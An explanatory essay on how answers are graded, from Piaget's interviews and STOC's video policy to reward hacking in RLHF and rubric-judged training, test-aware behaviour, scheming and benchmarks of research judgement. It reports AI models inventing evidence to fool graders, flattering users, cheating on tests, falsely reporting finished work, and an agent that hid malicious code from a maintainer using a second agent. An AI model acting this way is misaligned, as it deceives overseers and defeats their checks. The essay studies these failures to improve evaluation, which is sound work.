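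Piaget knew that an interview can create the beliefs it seems to reveal. A bored child may say anything, and an eager one may pick up the answer from the question. He thought a belief suggested by the interviewer was shallow, and that the child would usually drop it if the interviewer then suggested the opposite.

Even careful questioning can mislead. In 1974 the psychologists Susan Rose and Marion Blank studied a similar task with rows of counters. Six-year-olds did better when the interviewer asked about the number only after moving the counters, rather than both before and after. Children who heard the question twice may have inferred that their first answer was wrong. University students can draw the same inference from "Are you sure?" An examiner who asks this only after mistakes reveals that the answer is wrong, so she should ask it after correct answers too.

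Follow-up questions also make candidates harder to compare, since no two candidates are asked exactly the same questions. Examiners can reduce the problem by asking everyone the same opening questions and recording the follow-ups.

Questioning mostly tests the respondent and doesn't change how good the answer is. If Y is right, the council should follow it even if its author copied it from a friend and can't explain it, although the teacher would fail him.

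### Authors on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now wants evidence that authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. A conference gains little from speakers who can't answer basic questions about their results.

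Every paper submitted to STOC 2027 therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. The *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but not to deliver it. The video may not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Submissions without a video count as withdrawn.

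STOC's *Call for Papers* keeps the written paper as the main object of review, but the video instructions also allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper with a correct and important proof could therefore be rejected. Such a rule makes sense for choosing speakers for a meeting but much less for identifying the best theorems, and the conference tries to do both.

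A recording also doesn't let an examiner interrupt, and interruptions are what make an oral examination informative. An author who doesn't understand a proof could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. This would take some effort, and enough rehearsal may lead the author to understand the proof, but five minutes of live questions would be harder to prepare for than half an hour of uninterrupted talk.

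Live questions would be difficult to arrange on this scale. The public list of submissions to STOC contains 1,665 papers, so watching every video once would take roughly 555 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and the organisers expect them to be most useful when someone suspects that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper. The organisers describe this as an experiment, and the conference will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

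### Interviewing an AI model

Developers and outside researchers sometimes interview AI models too. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, includes an assessment by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Eleos asked the model about its possible experiences and preferences, and varied how it framed the conversation.

By default, the model expressed uncertainty about whether it was conscious. But its position shifted readily with the framing, and Eleos stressed this suggestibility as a reason not to take such statements at face value. Piaget would have called these suggested beliefs. A developer can also train a model to give particular answers about itself, a difficulty Piaget did not face with children. Consistent replies might then reflect only the training.

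Questioning still has an advantage with AI models that it lacks with people, because the interviewer can return to the same point in a conversation and ask a different question without the first attempt affecting the reply. If a student retracts a correct answer after being asked "Are you sure?", the examiner can't tell whether the question caused the retraction. With a model, she can run the conversation fifty times with the question and fifty times without it. This would show how much the question changes the replies, but not which reply reflects the model's understanding.

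### What this way of judging costs

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes. If two examiners question each of 30 students for 20 minutes, they spend a combined 20 hours, not counting the time to write their judgments. Respondents also have to prepare. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts reports in *The STOC Video* (2026) that she spent half a week on a polished public talk about a paper. A review video can be much plainer, but making five would still take up much of an author's week.

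An examiner can also be swayed by how a respondent speaks, overrating a weak argument delivered confidently or underrating a good one delivered nervously. Good prose has a similar effect on readers, but in conversation the respondent's accent, age and manner can also influence the examiner. One remedy is to have a colleague who didn't hear the conversation judge the transcript, though this takes more time.

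The respondent's identity is also hard to hide. Moss saw knowledge of the context as an advantage, and it often helps: a teacher who knows that a student has just changed schools can interpret a gap in an essay correctly. But the same knowledge also allows favouritism and prejudice. Nagl cites studies in which grades in the German state examinations differed by gender and by the origin of candidates' names, though such differences alone don't show that the examiners were biased. STOC has dropped anonymous submission, partly so that authors take responsibility for their work. Reviewers could have kept some protection against bias by recording an opinion of the anonymous paper before they learned the names and watched the video.

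Finally, judgements in words are difficult to combine. Someone comparing six AI models on 400 questions can't do much with 2,400 short essays. She can count how many answers the readers would accept, or ask the readers to sort the faults they found into types, but then she loses the qualifications that made the judgements worth writing. If she enters the engineer's verdict on Y in a spreadsheet as "accept", anyone using the spreadsheet won't know to check the junctions first.

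## Answers produced to satisfy the grader

A grade can mean something different once someone uses it to choose or shape answers. Suppose a magazine receives 100 essays and prints the one with the highest score. That essay is probably good, but the grader probably also overrated it, because an error in an essay's favor helps it win.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose a grader scores 100 essays, and each score is the essay's quality plus the grader's error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the highest score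 is quality and half is error. The top-scoring essay therefore has an expected quality of about 1.8, compared with 0 for an essay picked at random and 2.5 for the best essay.

In general, for normal distributions like these,

expected quality = score × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(error)].

On average, the fraction of the winning score that reflects quality equals the reliability of a single grade, here .50. A second grader whose errors are independent of the first's would give the winner only 1.8 on average. If four such graders had averaged their scores from the start, the reliability would have been .80 and the winning score about 2.8, of which 2.2 would have been quality.

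Choosing from more essays still helps in this model. The highest-scoring essay out of 10,000 has an expected quality of 2.7, although its score is expected to overstate its quality by 2.7. But the benefit depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the grader scores 99% of essays perfectly, but the other 1% contain something that fools her into adding ten points. Those essays are no better or worse on average than the rest.

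| Essays to choose from | Chance that at least one fools the grader | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.8 |

Here a wider choice makes the winner worse. (With many more essays its quality slowly recovers, because the grader is then picking the best of several essays that fooled her.)

Training a model on the scores adds another problem, because it changes the answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a language model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a tidy summary at the top adds an undeserved half point, soon every answer will start with one. The errors then grow with training and no longer average out across answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model's scores rise this way while its answers get no better,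 or get worse.

### Good work, the grader's tastes and deception

A respondent can earn a higher grade by learning what good work is, learning what the grader happens to like, or misleading the grader.

Students coached to a rubric usually do some of the first two. A teacher who goes through the bridge rubric before the exam may teach her class to work out yearly costs and to check that the recommendation follows from the figures. Those students will write better advice for any reader, and Nagl cites evidence that students do better when teachers use rubrics to help them learn. But if she has noticed that the examiner likes headings and technical vocabulary, she may teach those too. That would probably raise their marks, since law graders give higher marks to answers with more legal jargon. A student who invents a traffic survey to support a weak recommendation, however, is misleading the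 examiner about whether the advice is sound.

All three raise the score, so the score can't distinguish them. Changing the conditions of grading often can:

| What the respondent has learned | Another careful grader with different tastes | The same grader with time to check everything |
|---|---|---|
| What good work is | The gain remains | The gain remains |
| The grader's tastes | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |
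| How to mislead the grader | The gain may remain | The gain disappears |

An AI system can produce answers that satisfy the grader without intending to deceive. If answers with invented evidence score well, training will make invented evidence more common. The text of an answer can also manipulate LLM judges that use rubrics.

### Training on human approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict their verdicts, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and chatbots learn to give such answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which training on these preferences sometimes led models to agree with people at the expense of truth. It also notes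 that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training also makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. When the model was trained with a reward model based on judgements of this task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model based on general preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In both cases, the model was hardly more often correct after training, but it had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a programming task, it learned to write code that was harder to read and that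 passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try.

These results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the code. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the extract shown to the answering model was too short to contain the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three experiments, and without the human evaluators. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

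So the 2024 figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. They come from a case in which the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could learn little except how to sound right. Even then, reward hacking wasn't inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, it learned very little and still didn't reward hack.

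Rewarding persuasion directly has a clearer effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a listener's belief. On a set of cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, the models went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. A developer who rewards approval doesn't intend to reward persuasion, but the two rewards become similar when the person approving can't check the claims.

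### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly train models on open-ended tasks by having an LLM judge check each answer against a rubric and using the total score as the reward. This reward has the same faults as other total scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a model can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easier ones, as Z did.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in a long run, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to questions from a different source. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its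 peak.

If the stronger judge were merely stricter, it would give lower scores throughout, but its scores would not fall while the other judge's rose. The researchers concede that they can't tell from the curves alone whether the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers did. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues, from 2023, that found the same rise and fall with reward models.

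Answers produced to satisfy the grader can result from two faults. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find misapplied criteria, they measured every 25 steps how much of a model's newly gained credit a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

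| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges' most common error was to give full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

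Training with the strong judge still produced answers that did better on the rubrics but worse in other ways. The researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with that judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

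The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it might go wrong. Sadler objected that any list of criteria leaves something out. This matters more here than in an ordinary exam, because training pushes the model towards faults the list doesn't penalize.

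This also limits how much reassurance a developer can take from other tests. On HealthBench, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three-quarters of its weight is for including things, so its scores could rise for the same reason. The panel without rubrics can be wrong too, and it may have undervalued thorough answers. Still, the trained model also made more false claims, which are hard to count as thoroughness.

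### Confident judges and disputed answers

Using several judges is an obvious remedy if one judge's preferences distort training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model separately with each of five judges, using identical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from .257 to between .296 and .339, depending on the judge. Averaging two judges' scores during training gave .307, between the results for each judge alone.

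They then used the judges' confidence. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each rating, and its weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of its ratings).

Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, while another is split evenly between 2 and 5. The first gets a weight of 1. The second has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it gets a weight of about 0.31. The combined rating is 3.9, compared with 3.75 for a plain average. The method also ignores answers on which the two judges' ratings differ by more than a cutoff, here 1.2 points. With both changes, the score rose to .364.

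The gain may be partly luck. In a test with a different pair of judges and no confidence weights, a cutoff of 1.2 points raised the score from .314 to .330, but cutoffs of 1.0 and 1.4 lowered it to .301 and .273. It is hard to see why only the middle cutoff would help. One of the training judges also graded the final answers, although the method still came first when an unrelated model regraded them. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the method's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

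If one judge notices a dangerous error that the other misses, ignoring the disputed answer discards the warning, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A judge can also be confidently wrong, so confidence weights don't protect against an answer that fools it completely.

Training with a single judge led the model to write overly long answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of answers that reached a limit of about 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose slightly, from .296 to .314, so the extra text had apparently not helped the answers meet the rubrics.

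### Tuning answers to one judge

A developer can also adapt answers to a judge without training the model, by changing the model's instructions. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with questions from Swiss law exams. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for four models over six rounds, using feedback from either a strict judge or a lenient one. Each judge then graded answers written with the instructions developed from the other judge's feedback. The table gives the range of gains across the four models on a 100-point scale.

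| Instructions tuned to | Gain under the same judge | Gain under the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 2.8 to 6.0 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
| Lenient judge | 4.2 to 6.7 | 3.5 to 12.1 |

Instructions tuned to the strict judge transferred poorly for most models, while those tuned to the lenient judge transferred well. For three of the four models, the strict judge even rated answers higher when they were written with the lenient judge's instructions than with its own. The content of the instructions suggests why. The strict judge mostly criticized answers for including things they shouldn't have, and the procedure turned these criticisms into narrow rules, such as not to mention particular articles of the criminal code. The lenient judge's feedback led to general advice on how to structure a legal analysis.

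Score gains that also appear under a different judge are more likely to reflect better work, but two judges can have the same preferences. The researchers read the ten answers that had improved most and found their analysis more detailed and legally plausible. All ten were also longer, and no human examiner graded the answers.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to see exactly when a model starts to exploit them. They could then measure how much of a rising score came from those biases, which isn't possible with a judge whose faults are unknown.

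### When the respondent suspects a test

If a model can tell when it is being graded, it may behave better then than at other times, so even a perfect grader's results can be a poor guide to how it behaves in general. Training can cause this difference. Because training changes behaviour through graded tasks, a model may learn to be careful only when a task shows signs of being graded, such as an artificial scenario or an obvious temptation to cheat.

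Suppose a model reports 98% of its mistakes when it suspects a test and 80% otherwise, and that it suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks. It will report about 96% of its mistakes in tests but only about 82% in real tasks, even if the grader judges every report correctly. In Kane's terms, the inference from the answer to the score is sound, but the inference from the score to performance on other tasks fails.

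Developers can check whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers mentions that the task looks like a test. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have acted differently, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Developers can learn more by making the same task look more or less like a test and seeing whether the behaviour changes, or by grading a sample of answers from ordinary use.

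### Christiano's warning and the case for better graders

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that people make now, and that nobody could stop them.

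Training rewards a model for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and more capable models are learning to game the scores. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a task. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the code. The first agent deceived a person whose approval it needed, but one case doesn't show how common such deception is.

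Developers can probably manage reward hacking for now. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger judge prevented most of the false credit. A *held-out grader*, which plays no part in training, can show when the answers stop improving, so the developer can stop training then. In the magazine example, a second grader with independent errors would have shown that the winning essay deserved about 1.8. But if the developer trains fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that the held-out grader scores highest, the developer is again selecting on error, this time the held-out grader's, and needs a fresh grader or fresh tasks.

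Changing what the judge rewards also helps. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no trick earns points every time. This raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 7 points late in training. The score still declined, but more slowly, and in science it fell 16 to 18 points from its peak.

Another approach gives the judge help from a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. The researchers then trained it to play a critic as well, which earned points by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared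 with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited each critique to 150 words. They could detect this because mathematics problems have known answers. On an essay or a research proposal, a critic that had learned to mislead the judge might look just like a good one.

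Christiano expects better graders to work for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This doubt is reasonable because, in most of the encouraging experiments, researchers could expose reward hacking in a small model because they had an answer key or much stronger models to check it. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as a check.

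## Answers the grader cannot fully check

When no stronger model can check an AI system's answer, people have to judge it. This is easy for some tasks. Someone who couldn't write a fast sorting program can still run it and see whether the list comes out in order. But she may be much worse at judging whether a line of research deserves ten years of work.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree about it. A *fuzzy task*, such as grading an essay, has no such criteria. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) take this distinction from Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, and add another. They call a task *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

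Whether a picture contains a bus is a fuzzy question, but it is easy to supervise because almost everyone can recognise a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like one. A question with an exact answer can be hard to supervise, at least for people without the right instrument. For example, most guesses at the answer to Edgeworth's question about five-pound notes and a sovereign were far too high.

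| | Easy to supervise | Hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Do 600 and 500 make 1,100? | How many notes weigh as much as a sovereign, judged without a scale? |
| Fuzzy | Does this picture show a bus? | Is this research proposal worth funding? |

A scale settles the question about the sovereign, but there is no such instrument for the research proposal.

How much experts agree doesn't show how hard a task is to supervise. Two readers may rank essays differently because they have different, defensible standards. Experts can also agree on something false. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and they gave up this belief only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

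### An argument about safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One plan is to let AI agents do more and more of this research, with each generation of agents helping to check the next. Before the developer releases a new model, the agents and their human colleagues estimate the chance that it is *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming:

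1. Developers need an accurate estimate of the risk before they release a new model.
2. Making this estimate requires fuzzy judgements that people are systematically bad at.
3. Human approval therefore doesn't show that the judgements are right, and agents trained on approval will learn to make mistakes that people approve of.
4. The remaining errors will gather where reviewers tend to miss them.
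5. Developers can't count on experience to correct the errors, because a dangerous model may already be in use by then.
6. So agents need a better way than human approval to learn these judgements.

The second premise rests on two examples. One is deciding how well a test result predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere. Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they test its honesty in artificial situations or study weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results carry over.

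The other is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe and all depend on the same theory of how such models behave. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers tell us nothing. The chance of scheming is then

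0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times as high, although none of the ten papers need contain a mistake of its own.

The fourth premise follows partly from selection on grader error, since training reinforces the errors that reviewers let through. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people don't have.

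The evidence for this premise is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they include only the cases that someone caught. They don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, or whether reviewers miss more than they would in research done by humans.

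The fifth premise needs a qualification. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people can correct bad ideas through experiments and have a good record of judging results. He expects evaluation to be harder for conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting, where people can do little except think about an argument. On this view, developers can correct many mistakes by experimenting on weaker models, but they still have to judge whether the lessons apply to a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about that judgement.

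### Whether most judgement calls matter

Leike accepts that research is full of fuzzy judgement calls but thinks most of them don't matter much. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they would be able to notice errors the agents share and tell the agents to avoid them. He also thinks the agents need only match human researchers at first, and that developers can collect training data from those researchers. But he concedes that improving models at fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points.

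The counter-argument is that all research requires these judgement calls, including tasks that seem well defined. An agent that tests a model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret and present the results. Each choice can affect the overall judgement about safety, and reviewers can't recheck them all.

Leike is probably right about most judgment calls, since the choice of colours in a chart, for example, seldom changes a decision. But reviewers can concentrate on the calls that matter only if they know which ones those are, and few would have thought to check a file name. It also matters whether the errors are independent, because errors from a bad habit shared by every copy of an agent won't partly cancel out the way unrelated ones do.

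### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make one such judgement, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The researchers started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. After some editing, 45 questions remained. Claude then wrote new proposals, and the researchers kept three for each question, 135 in all.

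Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four researchers on each question then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Since the two pairs didn't talk to each other, Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not influenced her.

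| Researcher's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion, where guessing would give 50%. But this compares all judgements before the discussion with only the confident ones after it. Across all judgements, agreement was no higher after the discussion than before. Among confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, this could easily be due to chance. Discussion may have helped the members of each pair agree with each other without bringing them closer to the other pair.

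Baig and colleagues built the test from pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. After they limited each proposal to ten pairs, 92 pairs remained. To estimate human accuracy, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. The proposal with the higher score matched the correct answer 77% of the time. A more direct method, which used only people who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

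A model could in principle match the labels more than 77% of the time. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That equals .77 when p is about .87, so a judge who was always right would match the labels about 87% of the time.

None of the 19 models came close. They scored between about 41% and 60%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Someone guessing on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 judges guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it put more effort into reasoning, and it improved about as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

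Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, far worse than chance. This is probably because models favoured the proposal that best answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models they tested did 17 percentage points better on these pairs.

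The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models worked alone. The fairest conclusion is that the models matched the labels less often than researchers who had talked the proposals over with a colleague.

### What filtering for agreement leaves out

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement.

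| Cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A colleague who did |
| They had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise | 23% | Later experiments, perhaps |
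| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Nothing in the proposal |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

Over two-fifths of the disagreements came from different expectations or different weights, the differences a funding committee most needs to argue about. The filters remove many of these cases along with those caused by confusion or misreading, which are good reasons to discard a judgement. Of 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question, 65 passed the test for strong confidence, and only 19 of those also had a gap of two points. A bold proposal that made everyone hesitate would therefore be unlikely to appear in the benchmark.

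Some disputed pairs get through because the filters use only one researcher's confidence and scores. Such a pair has a single correct answer even if two readings are defensible, as with the Thai examiners. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could gain a lot by learning that person's taste.

High agreement also doesn't show that the preferred proposals would have led to better research. A model would lose points for identifying a flaw that all the researchers had missed. This makes TASTE a poor test of the judgements that are hardest to supervise, where people may all make the same mistake.

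Other tests score a model's research decisions by their results. In *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), a model plans experiments on eight AI research problems and a separate coding agent carries them out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear feedback, and the model didn't choose which problem to work on.

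Choosing a good research question may be harder for models than designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This fits the results of TASTE and TasteVal, though it is also easier to agree on whether a study is well designed than on whether its question is worth asking.

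### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Experts who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that a particular argument against it is weak. In the bridge example, a grader can see that "the traffic counts may leave out market days" is a better objection than "people like bridges" without knowing whether Answer Y is right. Grading arguments therefore avoids some of the difficulty of grading conclusions.

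*LMCA* (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a set of 560 short texts that each defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against them. The topics include decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. Experts rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. According to the research institute Epoch AI, there are seven ratings, including how central the argument is to the position, how strong it is and whether it is correct, as well as an overall rating. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'.

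We can't expect the score to reach 100, because the experts' ratings also contain errors. To estimate this *noise ceiling*, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues concluded from the agreement between experts that an ideal judge would score about 85. If the errors are random, a correlation of .85 means the ratings have a reliability of .85², or about .72.

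The ceiling allows for random errors but not for a bias that the raters share. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so the scores mostly reflect how well a model reproduces one expert's standards. The checks with other raters make it unlikely that these standards are merely personal, but experts from a different philosophical tradition might rate the same arguments differently.

Accurate ratings of individual arguments also don't determine the conclusion. If a position faces three moderately strong objections, someone still has to decide whether two of them are the same objection and whether together they defeat the position. The same problem arises with the ten papers on scheming.

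### Training a judge on expert ratings

Models that judge arguments badly can be trained on the experts' ratings. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to read an argument from LMCA and rate it from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. On arguments the model had not seen in training, the training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

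Most of the improvement came from recognising bad arguments. In one test set, the experts had given 58 arguments written by AI models almost no credit. Before training, Qwen gave 29% of these at least nine-tenths of full marks, compared with 10% of equally bad arguments written by people. After training, it rated none in either group that highly. Fluent writing may have inflated the untrained model's ratings. But the researchers had used other AI judges to filter the model-written arguments, so the set may also contain an unusual number that such judges overrate.

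To test whether the trained judge had merely learned to distrust a certain style, the researchers reworded the arguments, and the improvement remained. On Chinese translations, the trained judge at first did worse than the original model in two of five trials, but in one trial longer training greatly improved its results in both languages. But rewording removes only some surface features, because an argument that mentions an impressive name or opens with a concession will usually still do so in a paraphrase.

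The researchers have not yet used this judge to train another model, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when they do. Rejecting obvious rubbish is a useful start, but a model in training would soon stop producing it. The judge would then have to tell good arguments from ones that only look good, which is much harder.

### Testing for consistency

A grader who can't tell whether any single answer is right may still notice that two answers contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a river crossing will hold up, and a 70% chance that it will hold up and need no repairs. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so at least one figure is wrong, and the grader can see this without knowing anything about the crossing.

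Cooper and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, called *ACCoRD* (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). It puts related questions to separate copies of the same model and checks whether the answers obey rules such as

P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

Other rules concern preferences. A model that prefers option A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. AI models wrote nearly 14,000 tests of 18 types, and the researchers checked and approved the 567 that count towards a model's score.

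Consistency tests rely only on the rules of logic and probability, so they can work on questions far beyond the grader's competence. They can reveal errors, but they can't confirm that an answer is right. A model that answered 50% to both questions about the crossing would pass, and so would a model with a coherent but false theory. Training a model on these tests could make it better at defending a mistake consistently.

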